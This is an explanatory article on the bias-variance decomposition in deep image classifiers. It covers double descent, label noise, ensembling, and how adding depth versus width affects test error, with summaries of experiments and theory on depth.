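Most image classifiers train with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. Yang and colleagues split this loss into bias and variance using a different kind of average. For each class, they averaged the logarithms of the networks' probabilities and undid the logarithm, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. The bias term is the loss of this averaged prediction. The variance term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the averaged prediction and each network's prediction. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

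In the two-class example, the averaged prediction of the deep networks gives the true class a probability of 0.77. Their bias term is 0.27 and their variance term is 0.20, for a total loss of 0.47. The shallow networks have no variance and a loss of 0.51. On these same predictions, the deep networks are therefore better by cross-entropy, slightly worse by squared error and much worse by accuracy. A claim that variance "dominates" at some depth or width holds only for the loss used to measure the variance.

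The estimator for cross-entropy is also less reliable. Yang and colleagues had no unbiased version, and the one they used overestimated bias and underestimated variance. They trained on five separate sets of 10,000 images each and repeated the procedure four times. With each repetition, the bias estimate fell and the variance estimate rose, but the curves kept their shape.

### The classical trade-off

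The idea of a bias-variance trade-off goes back to at least 1952 in statistics. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) made it standard in machine learning with *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance", and that in neural networks variance grows with the number of hidden units. On this view, a designer should look for the width that minimizes the sum of bias and variance.

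Bias and variance can both fall when test error falls, so the decomposition alone does not imply a trade-off between them. Lower bias would require higher variance only if test error stayed the same.

Geman and colleagues' experiments supported the trade-off for simpler methods, such as classifying a digit by a vote among the most similar training examples. Neal (2019) points out in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* that their results for neural networks were less clear. On handwritten digits, variance fell as the networks got wider over roughly the last two-thirds of the range of widths. Geman and colleagues attributed this drop to convergence problems, and perhaps to stopping the training early, and kept their conclusion.

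Neal and colleagues tested the claim again on networks with one hidden layer and no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. On MNIST, both bias and variance fell as the hidden layer grew wider. Variance also fell with width on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The result held when they cut the MNIST training set to 100 images, provided they tuned the size of the training steps for each width.

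Variance due to sampling rose slowly with width and then levelled off, whereas variance due to optimization kept falling once the networks were large enough to fit the training set. In one experiment, Neal and colleagues fitted 100 networks to noisy points along a sine wave. The fitted curves varied a lot with 15 hidden units but were much more alike with 10,000. The researchers note that variance follows a different trend when depth changes instead of width.

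### Double descent

Falling variance explains why very wide networks do well, but in some experiments test error also rises over a range of intermediate sizes. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) named this pattern double descent. Test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, then falls again, often below the lowest point of the classical U-shaped curve.

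A clear example is a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer, trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. The number of random features in that layer sets the model's size. With 10,000 features, the model had just enough capacity to fit every label, and its predictions on new digits were useless. With many more features, it predicted new digits more accurately than at any smaller size.

Beyond the threshold, many settings of the weights fit the training set exactly. Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest weights, which tends to give a smooth function. Adding features makes more exact fits available, so the one with the smallest weights becomes smoother. With 40 random features, their curve through ten points swung widely between the points, but with 4,000 it was much smoother. The total size of the weights, suitably scaled, fell from about 695 to 159. Ordinary training may similarly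 favor small weights in networks in which all layers are trained, but this is a conjecture.

In fully connected networks, Belkin and colleagues found that the threshold falls where the number of weights equals the number of training images times the number of classes. With 4,000 digits and ten classes, that means 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units. They inferred that ImageNet might need around a billion weights to reach it, more than many ImageNet networks have, so the classical U-shaped curve might be the better guide there. The rule doesn't seem to carry over to convolutional networks. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) gave all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images random labels. The rule puts the threshold at 500,000 weights, but the peak for their five-layer network came at about 76,000.

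Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, showed the pattern in modern image classifiers by changing the width of 18-layer residual networks and five-layer convolutional networks. They located the peak by what they call effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Test error behaves unusually when this number is close to the size of the training set. The measure depends on the labels and the length of training as well as on the architecture, which leads to several further effects:

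- **Harder training sets move the peak.** Data augmentation, wrong labels and extra training images all make the training set harder to fit, so the peak moves to wider networks.
- **Training time can produce its own double descent.** With label noise, the test error of a wide network fell, rose around the point where it began to fit all the training images, and fell again with further training.
- **More data sometimes fails to help.** Because extra images move the peak to the right, there was a range of widths at which four times as many images did not lower the test error of the five-layer networks.

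Whether a peak appears depends on the data. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the residual networks showed only a plateau in test error near the threshold. The plateau became a peak when Nakkiran and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones. On CIFAR-100 there was a peak even with the original labels.

Double descent often disappears when training stops at the best moment, because a network that stops early never fits its training set completely. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, residual networks on CIFAR-100 without added label noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent is generally absent from studies of how vision transformers and language models improve with size. A rise in test error in a larger network is therefore not enough to conclude that the error will fall again at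 even larger sizes. The size at which the network first fits its training set is a better guide to whether it will.

### Variance that rises and then falls

Double descent contradicts the assumption that variance always grows with model size, but not the bias–variance account itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes double descent largely to the variance term, which can grow very large near the interpolation threshold and then fall again.

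Yang and colleagues measured bias and variance directly in 34-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with squared-error loss. They varied the number of filters in the first group of layers from 2 to 64, where 16 is standard. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. They found the same patterns in other architectures, on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, and with different amounts of weight decay and training data. The steady fall in variance that Neal and colleagues reported is consistent with these results if most of their networks were already wider than the peak, and some of their curves do show an early hump.

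The shape of the test error curve depends on the relative size of bias and variance. In the main experiment, bias was much larger than variance, so test error fell steadily despite the hump in variance. When the two are closer in size, test error falls, rises and falls again, which is called double descent. With cross-entropy loss and only 10,000 training images, variance dominated, and test error rose and then fell.

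In a simplified model that Yang and colleagues solved exactly, variance rises and then falls as the network widens, while total error only decreases. The input has d numbers, and the network has one layer of p hidden units with fixed random weights and no rectifiers. Training adjusts only the output weights, with almost no regularization and far more training examples than d. The network can use only p random directions of the input. If g = p/d is the share of directions it can use, with g at most 1, the squared bias is (1 − g)², the variance is g(1 − g), and their sum is 1 − g.

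| Share of input directions in use (g) | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Narrow networks can use so little of the input that their outputs are all close to zero and so differ little from each other. When the networks are half as wide as the input, each uses a different half of it, so their predictions vary most. At full width, every network can use the whole input, and the random first layer no longer matters. With so much training data, the variance in this model comes entirely from random initialization. Real networks also train their early layers and have limited data, so their variance may peak at a different width.

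### How wrong training labels raise the variance

In these experiments, label noise means replacing the labels of some training images with random classes. Yang and colleagues found that more noise raised the variance until its peak was high enough to cause a peak in test error. This explains why researchers often had to add wrong labels to see double descent on CIFAR-10.

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network at the interpolation threshold has effectively only one way to fit its training set. Fitting a few wrong labels then distorts the function over a wide area, and a different training sample would distort it in different places. A much larger network has many ways to fit the same images, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels while still doing well on most new images. They offer this as an intuition, and theory supports it for linear models but not yet for deep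 networks.

They also argue that the labels need not be random. If the labels came instead from a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn, its test error would behave the same way. Yet there would be no noise in the statistical sense, because an ideal classifier could follow the rule perfectly. On this view, label noise stands in for anything that makes a dataset hard for a given kind of network. That would fit the peak on CIFAR-100, which has many classes and few images of each.

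### Bias and variance on single images

Averages over a test set don't show how bias and variance relate on individual images. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, estimated both for each test image, using between 10 and 100 trained networks for most of their experiments. For correctly classified images, the squared bias was roughly equal to the variance. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two quantities. In four residual networks, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the line explained between 97.7% and 99.6% of the variation, with slopes from 0.88 to 0.96. Misclassified images generally had more squared bias than variance.

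The images with the highest bias, where the average prediction is furthest from the label, mostly also have the highest variance, meaning that the networks' predictions for them differ most from each other. This pattern was weak or absent in very small networks and became clearer as the networks grew.

Chen and colleagues offer calibration as one reason. When a calibrated classifier gives classes 80% probability, those classes are correct 80% of the time. Suppose that for each of 100 images, 80% of the networks answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog", all with complete confidence. If the average prediction is calibrated, 80 of the images are cats. For the "cat" class alone, the squared bias is 0.04 on those 80 images and 0.64 on the other 20, an average of 0.16. The variance is also 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on every image.

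In this example, the averages match but the values for individual images do not. Calibration therefore explains equality only over groups of images with similar predictions, which is weaker than the close match Chen and colleagues measured. They also derived an approximate relationship from neural collapse, the clustering of features by class, but the derivation requires an extra assumption about how the features of test images scatter.

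### Averaging networks to remove variance

Averaging the predictions of M networks, each trained on an independent sample, gives the same bias as a single network but only 1/M of the variance. Chen and colleagues found that squared bias and variance are equal for correctly classified images, so a large enough ensemble would cut squared error on those images by about half.

Real ensembles usually remove less of the variance, because all the members train on the same images and differ only in their random start. Averaging them removes the variance due to optimization but leaves the variance due to sampling. In the very wide networks of Neal and colleagues, most of the remaining variance was due to sampling, so averaging over more random starts would have helped little. The random start matters much more near the interpolation threshold, where Nakkiran and colleagues found that ensembles helped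 considerably.

Cheng and Spiegel tested how much of the double descent peak an ensemble can remove. They trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the training labels replaced by random ones. The test error of single networks had the usual peak, but the averaged prediction of 32 or 64 networks improved steadily with width. These networks had the same training images and the same wrong labels, and differed only in their random start and the order of the images. In this setting, the peak therefore seems to come mainly from the random start rather than from the choice of training set.

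They then made every training label random. The best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, for a cross-entropy loss of about 2.30. At the peak, single networks had an average loss of 8.66, because they were confident in answers that were mostly wrong. Cheng and Spiegel compared this with a method that adds random noise to every weight update and averages predictions from many points along eight training runs. Its loss was 2.30. Averaging 16 ordinarily trained networks made the peak smaller but did not remove it.

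## Measured bias and variance as layers are added

Widening a network that already fits its training data exactly usually lowers its test error, because its variance falls. Adding layers also adds weights, but it does not affect variance in the same way. Three groups of researchers measured the effect in networks of many depths, and their results seem to conflict. Test error usually fell with depth in one study, barely changed in the best-controlled runs of another, and fell and then rose in the third. Much of the conflict arises because the studies used different depths, widths and kinds of network.

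### Residual networks with 18, 34 and 50 layers

Yang and colleagues extended their width experiment on CIFAR-10 by training residual networks of 18 and 50 layers alongside the 34-layer ones. As before, they trained each network on a random half of the training set, or 25,000 images. The standard 50-layer network uses a three-layer "bottleneck" block, whereas the 18- and 34-layer networks use a two-layer block. They gave the 50-layer network two-layer blocks so that the networks differed only in depth. They trained all three depths for the same number of epochs, with the same schedule for reducing the training step size.

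Deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance. The differences in variance were about 0.01, much smaller than the differences in bias, so total squared error usually fell as depth increased. A network has a squared error of 2 on an image if it is completely confident in the wrong class, so average squared error would rise by 0.01 if one answer in 200 changed from perfect to confidently wrong.

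Widening the network had the same effect at every depth as it had at 34 layers. Bias fell with depth except at the largest widths, where the 50-layer network had slightly higher bias than the two shallower ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a wide 50-layer network without bottleneck blocks. When they used bottleneck blocks in networks of 26, 38 and 50 layers, bias again fell with depth and variance rose.

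The networks, trained only on clean images, were also tested on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects. For the 34-layer network, both bias and variance were higher on the corrupted images than on the clean ones, and bias accounted for most of the increase. Adding layers lowered bias and raised variance on the corrupted images too, and the deeper networks made fewer mistakes. If bias is the main problem with corrupted images, adding layers is a sensible way to reduce it, at least up to 50 layers.

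Yang and colleagues warned that the benefit of adding layers may have a limit. Bias cannot fall below zero, so if variance keeps growing with depth, it will eventually increase by more than bias can still fall. They did not train networks deep enough to see this happen.

### Fully connected networks with up to 200 layers

Neal and colleagues studied simpler networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Each hidden layer had 100 units, and the deepest networks had 200 layers. Such networks are hard to train, so a deeper one might do worse on new images just because its training had made less progress. To rule this out, they trained every network to zero training error and then continued until the training loss reached 0.00005. They also tuned the size of the training steps separately for each depth.

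The rest of the procedure was similar to that of their width experiments, most of which used MNIST digits. They do not name the dataset for the depth experiments, but it was probably MNIST too.

They tried three versions of the network. The skip connections in the second version are residual connections around every two layers.

| Version | Test error | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lowest at 3 layers, then rises quickly | Does not fall steadily | Rises roughly in proportion to depth |
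| With skip connections | Lowest at 21 layers, then rises | Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises |
| With dynamical isometry | Rises by about 0.1 percentage points from 25 to 200 layers | Falls steadily | Rises slowly |

The plain networks with more than 20 layers reached the target loss, but they took a very long time. Skip connections made deeper networks easier to train, but test error still rose beyond 21 layers. Between 25 and 100 layers, test error varied by more than a percentage point.

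Dynamical isometry is a property of the starting weights: any very small change to the input image changes the output by the same amount, whichever pixels change. This means that all the singular values of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs equal 1. Ordinary careful initialization only keeps signals at a steady size on average, so the network can still stretch some changes and shrink others, and these distortions build up with depth.

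These runs are the best controlled of the depth experiments because differences in training explain less of the outcome. Test error hardly changed with depth, and the error bars for 25 to 100 layers overlapped. Neal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which convolutional networks with dynamical isometry did not get worse as they got deeper.

The steady fall in bias shows that deeper networks can have lower bias with suitable training, not that they normally do. Neal and colleagues tuned the step sizes so that bias would fall with depth, and took the fall as a sign that they had dealt with the training problems. The rise in variance is more convincing because they did not tune the networks to produce it, and it appeared in all three versions, although with skip connections variance dipped before it rose.

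### Why variance can rise with depth

Neal and colleagues separated the sources of variance as they had for width. As they added layers, the variance from the choice of training images stayed roughly constant, but the variance from random initialization grew, so the predictions of networks trained on the same images differed more at greater depth.

If the same is true of other networks, averaging the predictions of several deep networks trained from different random starts would remove most of the variance that depth adds. The classical explanation of overfitting is that a network with more capacity depends more on the particular images in its training set. These experiments do not support that explanation, because the part of the variance that would measure this dependence did not grow with depth.

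The growth also conflicts with a theory in the same paper. Consider a linear model with N weights and fewer training images than weights. Training changes the weights only in directions that combinations of the training images can reach. In all other directions the weights keep their random starting values, which add noise to the predictions. If each starting weight has variance 1/N, then the variance of the prediction for an image x is

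(1/N) × (squared length of the part of x that lies outside the training directions)

For an image of fixed length, this variance shrinks as the number of weights grows. Neal and colleagues derived a similar result for nonlinear networks. Their upper limit on the variance is proportional to L²/N, where L measures how strongly a prediction can respond to changes in the weights. The derivation requires that training leave the weights unchanged along a large set of directions and always bring them to the same point along the rest.

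The theory matches the results for width, where variance from the random start fell, but not the results for depth. Two adjacent layers of 100 units are connected by 10,000 weights, so a 200-layer network has about two million weights, roughly eight times as many as a 25-layer one. Unless L grows quickly with depth, the theory suggests that the deeper network should have less variance from its random start, but it had more.

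Neal and colleagues suspect that their assumptions become less accurate as depth increases. Units in the same layer interact during training only through the loss, but each layer feeds into the next, and the gradient of an early layer depends on the weights of all the later ones. Different starting weights may therefore lead the training of a deep network to quite different solutions. The researchers have not proved this intuition, and they recommended repeating the measurements with convolutional networks and better training methods.

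### A U-shaped curve in residual networks that interpolate

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, trained residual networks at 18 depths between 10 and 100 layers and at three widths, with 16, 32 or 64 filters in the first stage. They trained each combination of depth and width from three random starts. They based their recipe on that of Yang and colleagues, with squared-error loss, 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 epochs, and they randomly cropped and flipped the training images.

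At all three widths, test loss (here the average squared error on new images) fell and then rose as layers were added. Nichani and colleagues show the turning points on graphs but do not give their values. Because the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, they attribute the rise to the capacity of the deeper networks rather than to trouble with optimization. He and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 1,202-layer network, and it is distinct from degradation.

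By contrast, in networks with only 8 filters in the first stage, test loss levelled off with no clear rise, and even the deepest networks did not reach zero training loss. A narrow network needs many more layers than a wide one to fit the same images, so extra layers were still helping these networks fit the training data. Nichani and colleagues point out that in other studies where depth kept helping, the networks had also not fitted their training data. One example is EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers that grow in depth, width and image resolution together.

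Test loss also increased with depth on a smaller training set of 500 images per class, with 32 filters in the first stage and 2,000 epochs of training. This result comes from a single run, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

### Plain convolutional networks and ImageNet-32

Residual networks have features that could affect the result, such as shortcuts and the shrinking of feature maps between stages, so Nichani and colleagues repeated the experiment on a simpler stack of filtering layers with batch normalization. The first layer maps 3 channels to w channels, and the following layers keep w channels. The last layer produces one map per class, and the average of each map is the score for that class. They trained these networks with cross-entropy loss for up to 2,000 epochs and kept the version with the best training accuracy.

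The images came from CIFAR-10, reduced to 16 × 16 pixels, and from ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels. The researchers used only two, five or ten classes at a time. For ImageNet-32, the two classes were kit foxes and English setters, and the larger sets added other dogs and two kinds of cat. With 1,300 images per class, the largest ImageNet-32 training set had 13,000 images. The experiment shows that the effect can occur on ImageNet pictures, but gives little evidence about training on the full dataset, which has 1,000 classes and over a million images.

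Training accuracy rose towards 100% as the networks got deeper, so these plain networks did not suffer the degradation that He and colleagues observed. Test accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain depth on both datasets. With two and five classes, it kept falling as layers were added to networks that already fitted every training image. With ten classes and 16 filters per layer, test accuracy began to fall before the networks fitted every training image, or just as they did. With 32 filters, it kept falling well beyond the depth at which the networks fitted every training image.

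As depth increased, the convolutional networks' test accuracy fell toward that of a fully connected network with 4,096 units, and sometimes below it. A fully connected network does not share filters across positions and usually does badly on photographs. The very deep plain networks still used filters in every layer but lost most of the advantage that filters normally give.

### Where the extra layers went

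Each residual network in the main experiment has four stages. At the start of the second, third and fourth stages, the feature maps halve in height and width and the number of filters doubles. Up to 34 layers, Nichani and colleagues spread new blocks over the stages. Beyond that, they put every new block in the third stage.

The table shows how this changes the networks. The weight counts are approximate and are calculated from the number and size of the filters, assuming 64 filters in the first stage.

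| Layers | Blocks in each of the four stages | Share of blocks in the third stage | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 5 million |
| 18 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 25% | 11 million |
| 34 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 38% | 21 million |
| 50 | 3, 4, 14, 3 | 58% | 31 million |
| 100 | 3, 4, 39, 3 | 80% | 60 million |

A block in the third stage widens the patch of the image that a unit draws on by more than a block in the first stage does. Each 3 × 3 filtering layer widens the patch by two positions on the layer's input map. In the first stage, neighbouring positions are one pixel apart, so a two-layer block widens the patch by 4 pixels. In the third stage they are 4 pixels apart, so a block widens it by 16 pixels, half the width of a CIFAR image. After a few such blocks, every unit can draw on the whole image, and further blocks cannot widen the patch. A block in the third stage also has 16 times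 as many weights, because its layers take in and produce four times as many channels.

Nichani and colleagues tested whether the position of added blocks matters by adding them to only the first or only the third stage of networks with 32 filters in the first stage. Adding them to the third stage gave worse results. The researchers think this is because a block added after the feature maps have shrunk increases the effective depth more than one added earlier. They ran each version once.

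The curve beyond 34 layers therefore describes only one way of making a network deeper. Networks that distribute their blocks differently may reach their lowest error at another depth. For example, the revised residual design of Duta and colleagues reached its lowest CIFAR-10 error at 2,000 layers. That network also differed in its blocks, shortcuts and training set size, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from block placement alone.

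### Why the studies reached different results

Both studies of residual networks tested depths of 18, 34 and 50 layers and several of the same widths, with the same number of training images and similar recipes. Yang and colleagues stopped at 50 layers, while Nichani and colleagues continued to 100. If error follows a U-shaped curve as depth increases, measurements that stop before the minimum will show error only falling. Yang and colleagues' warning about variance is consistent with error rising at greater depths, although they did not predict where the rise would begin.

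Yang and colleagues also included much narrower networks, with as few as 2 filters in the first stage. Nichani and colleagues found that a network with 8 filters was too narrow to fit the training images even when it was very deep. Many of Yang and colleagues' networks therefore probably did not fit their training images perfectly, and depth would have helped them mainly by improving that fit.

The studies come closest to agreeing at high widths, where Yang and colleagues found that 50 layers had more bias than 18 or 34. They attributed this to training difficulties, but Nichani and colleagues trained networks of up to 100 layers with the same kind of block and reported no difficulty reaching near-zero training loss. The higher bias at 50 layers may therefore be the start of the rise in the U-shaped curve, which would then come from bias rather than variance. Nichani and colleagues did not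 split the error of their residual networks into bias and variance, so their experiment cannot confirm this.

The results also differ in the quantity on the vertical axis. Nichani and colleagues describe the curve for residual networks in terms of test loss, which can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a network with two classes gets 10 images in 100 wrong and assigns the wrong class a probability of 0.8 each time. Those mistakes contribute 0.128 to the average squared error. If a deeper network makes the same mistakes with a probability of 1, they contribute 0.2. Only a user who relies on the probabilities, rather than just the labels, would notice the difference. The result for plain convolutional networks does not have this ambiguity, because accuracy itself fell.

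Weight decay may also matter. Yang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005. In a separate test with 10,000 training images, variance was higher when they reduced it to 0.0001. Nichani and colleagues do not say how much weight decay they used, if any. If they used less, the deeper networks would probably have had more variance, and the upturn would have come earlier or been steeper.

The experiments of Neal and colleagues differ from both in almost every respect. If the images were MNIST digits, even shallow networks would have classified nearly all of them correctly, leaving little bias for extra layers to remove. Neal and colleagues also stopped training at a fixed training loss, whereas networks of different depths may reach different losses after a fixed number of epochs. All three studies are still compatible with variance that grows with depth. They differ mainly in how much bias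 was left to remove and whether the deeper networks removed it.

### Extra depth compared with extra width

Nichani and colleagues also widened residual networks that already interpolated, without changing their depth, and test error fell. The number of weights alone therefore cannot explain the U-shaped curve. Going from 34 to 100 layers in their design multiplies the number of weights by about 2.8. Widening a 34-layer network from 32 to about 54 filters in its first stage would add about as many weights, and their results suggest that this is safer.

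Adding weights by enlarging the filters can also do harm. Nichani and colleagues found that test loss rose with filter size in networks of 10 and 18 layers. Larger filters, like extra layers, let each unit combine information from a larger area of the picture. Extra width does not, because it only adds more filters covering the same area. This would explain why width affects test loss differently, but the filter experiment used a single run for each setting and cannot establish the cause.

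Neal and colleagues found that widening a network lowered the variance caused by random initialization, while adding layers raised it. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, variance eventually fell as networks got wider, but deeper networks had more variance at each width.

### Whether to remove layers once a network interpolates

The experiments of Nichani and colleagues only partly support the rule suggested by the U-shaped curve, which is to stop adding layers, or remove some, once a network fits its training images perfectly. With 64 filters in the first stage, every network they trained had 100% training accuracy, including the one with only 10 layers, but test loss still fell for a while as they added layers. Reaching 100% training accuracy is therefore a poor signal for when to stop, because stopping at the first depth that reached it would have given a worse network than the best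 one available.

Once training error reaches zero, it can no longer distinguish between depths, so it is better to choose a depth by testing on images the network has not trained on. Comparing a few depths with several random starts each would show whether test error is still falling, and whether any rise is larger than the differences between runs. The blocks should stay in the same proportions across stages, or the comparison will mix the effect of depth with the effect of where the layers were added.

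The right measure of error depends on the task. A rise in squared error matters to someone who uses the network's probabilities to make medical decisions, even if accuracy is unchanged, but probably not to someone sorting holiday photographs. Expected image quality matters too, because the deeper networks of Yang and colleagues did better on corrupted images, which might justify a small loss on clean ones.

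These results do not directly apply to a network that has not fitted its training images. The 8-filter networks of Nichani and colleagues improved with extra layers as long as those layers helped them fit the data. None of the three studies included vision transformers, whose late blocks can stop contributing for the separate reason that their attention maps become nearly identical.

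## Why a middle depth can generalize best

The residual networks of Nichani and colleagues had their lowest test loss at a middle depth, even though nearly all of them fitted their training images. The benefit of adding some layers is easier to explain than the harm of adding more, because mathematicians have proved that deep networks can represent some functions with far fewer units than shallow ones.

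### Functions that need many layers

The tent function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as the input reaches 1. Two rectifier units can compute it, as 2 × max(0, x) − 4 × max(0, x − ½). Feeding its output into a second tent gives two peaks, because the first tent covers the range from 0 to 1 twice. Each further tent doubles the number of peaks, so ten tents in sequence use 20 units and give 512 peaks. A curve with 512 peaks has 1,023 bends, and a network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to produce it, because each unit adds at most one bend.

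Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, used this contrast to prove a general theorem. Feeding one function into another multiplies the number of oscillations, while adding units to an existing layer only adds to that number, and a function with few oscillations cannot stay close to one with many. For every whole number k, there is a rectifier network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that differs from every network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units by at least 1/64, averaged over inputs between 0 and 1.

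The theorem favours depth only when k is large. With k = 10, the deep network has 2,008 layers and 3,012 units, but the theorem rules out 10-layer networks only up to 1,024 units, fewer than the deep network has. With k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and about 24,000 units, and the theorem rules out 20-layer networks of up to about a million units. However, 16,008 layers is far more than any practical image classifier has.

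The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier result by Telgarsky with a sharper contrast between deep and shallow networks. For each k, there is a classification problem that a network with 2k layers of at most two units each solves without mistakes, but a shallow network misclassifies a constant share of the points unless its number of units grows exponentially with k.

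### Functions that training cannot find

Training may fail to find a function that a deep network can represent. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies this with fractals. One example replaces a square with four smaller squares that do not touch, then does the same to each new square, and so on for n levels. Points inside the smallest squares are in the positive class, and points outside them are in the negative class.

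A deep network can classify these points efficiently by folding the four copies onto one another, so that the next layers process all four at once. For a five-level fractal in the plane, 11 layers of 40 units are enough. With only 4 layers, the same construction takes 10,240 units per layer. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also proved that the width a shallower network needs grows exponentially with the ratio of the fractal's levels to the network's layers.

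Whether training succeeds depends on where the negative points lie. A crude rule would be to label a point positive if it lies in any square that remains after the first j levels. This rule classifies every positive point correctly, and its accuracy rises from 50% at j = 0 to 100% at j = n. If most negative points lie in the wide gaps of the early levels, the rule is already accurate after a level or two, and a shallow network can do nearly as well as a deep one. If most lie in the tiny gaps of the last level, accuracy stays near 50% until j is close to n.

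Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that, for their fractal data, gradient-based training is likely to fail when the data depend on the fine details, even if the network is deep enough to represent the answer exactly. A plausible reason is that no partial solution does much better than guessing, so training in small steps makes little progress. They conjecture that, in general, training a deep network works only if a shallower one could approximate the answer.

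If the conjecture holds for photographs, extra layers refine a function that a shallower network already approximates. This would fit the shrinking gains that He and colleagues measured on ImageNet as they added layers.

### Capacity grows with weights times layers

The classical argument against depth is based on capacity. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a network is the size of the largest set of inputs that it can label in every possible way with two labels, given suitable weights. For every function the network can represent, statistical theory guarantees that the gap between training and test error is at most about √(v/n), where v is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples.

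*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) gives an upper bound of roughly W × L × log W on the VC dimension of rectifier networks, where W is the number of weights and L the number of layers. In the derivation, each weight counts once for its own layer and once for every later layer, so weights near the input add most to the bound. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, cite a lower bound of nearly the same size, so some networks do have about this much capacity.

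Doubling the number of layers at a fixed width doubles both W and L, so the bound roughly quadruples. Adding a million weights therefore raises the bound more if they form new layers than if they widen existing ones. This agrees with the experiments in which adding width was safer than adding depth, but the bound is far too loose to explain them.

Bounds on overfitting that depend only on a network's architecture and the number of training images are loose. In the random-label experiment on CIFAR-10, networks memorized the training set but got 90% of new images wrong, so any such bound must allow a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test error. It must allow the same gap when the labels are correct, even though the actual gap is then often below 10 points. Knowing a network's capacity is therefore enough to tell that it could overfit badly, but not whether it will.

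Telgarsky proved a limit on memorization. A network with p weights and l layers gets at least a quarter of random two-class labels wrong once the number of inputs exceeds about 8pl² times a logarithm. For 269,000 weights and 20 layers, 8pl² alone is about 860 million, or 17,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Real image collections are usually too small for the theorem to apply.

### Measuring the trained network instead

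Li and Xu tried to avoid this problem by measuring the complexity of one trained network instead of everything its architecture could represent. They use the effective rank of each layer, which is roughly the number of directions in which its features vary appreciably across the training images. They multiply each layer's effective rank by the sum of its width and the previous layer's width, then add the results across layers to get what they call the Riemannian dimension. A layer whose features vary in only a few directions adds little, even if it has many weights. Their bound on the gap between training and test error is about √(Riemannian dimension/n), where n is the number of training images.

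They tested the idea on residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. The gap in the table is test error minus training error, in percentage points. Training error was at most 0.16%, so the gap nearly equals the test error.

| Layers | Gap | VC estimate | Riemannian dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.52 | 67 million | 8.8 million |
| 32 | 6.95 | 193 million | 10.0 million |
| 44 | 6.27 | 387 million | 6.3 million |
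| 56 | 6.37 | 651 million | 5.2 million |
| 74 | 6.15 | 1,179 million | 3.2 million |
| 110 | 5.76 | 2,723 million | 2.6 million |

The VC estimate rose fortyfold while the gap shrank. The Riemannian dimension mostly fell along with the gap, but it rose between 20 and 32 layers. (The slight rise in the gap between 44 and 56 layers is small enough to be chance.)

The rise at 32 layers may come from the method. To save memory, Li and Xu compressed the features of each layer, which limited the rank they could measure to an eighth of the layer's size or less. All the layers they list for the 20- and 32-layer networks have a measured rank of exactly an eighth of their size. If the true ranks were higher, the method could not show how they differed between the two networks, and the 32-layer network may look more complex only because it has more layers.

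The bound is also too loose to guarantee anything. Ignoring its constant factor, it is √(2.6 million / 50,000), or about 7, for the 110-layer network, while an error gap cannot exceed 1. Only the bound's trend is informative, and it matched the error gap less well when width changed instead of depth. In fully connected networks on MNIST, the Riemannian dimension fell steadily as the layers widened from 64 to 4,096 units, but the gap moved irregularly between 1.6 and 2.2 points.

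None of these experiments includes a network that got worse with depth, so they don't test whether the measure would detect a rise in test error. The 1,202-layer network of He and colleagues would be a better test because it had a higher test error than their 110-layer one. Li and Xu also treated the residual networks as fully connected in their calculations, which ignores the sharing of filters across positions.

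### A network simple enough to calculate

Nichani and colleagues instead looked for a model in which they could calculate the effect of each layer exactly. When a network is extremely wide and the training steps are tiny, each weight hardly changes. Training then gives the same predictions as kernel regression, which uses a fixed formula, K(x, x′), to measure how similar two images x and x′ are. The formula for such a network is called its neural tangent kernel.

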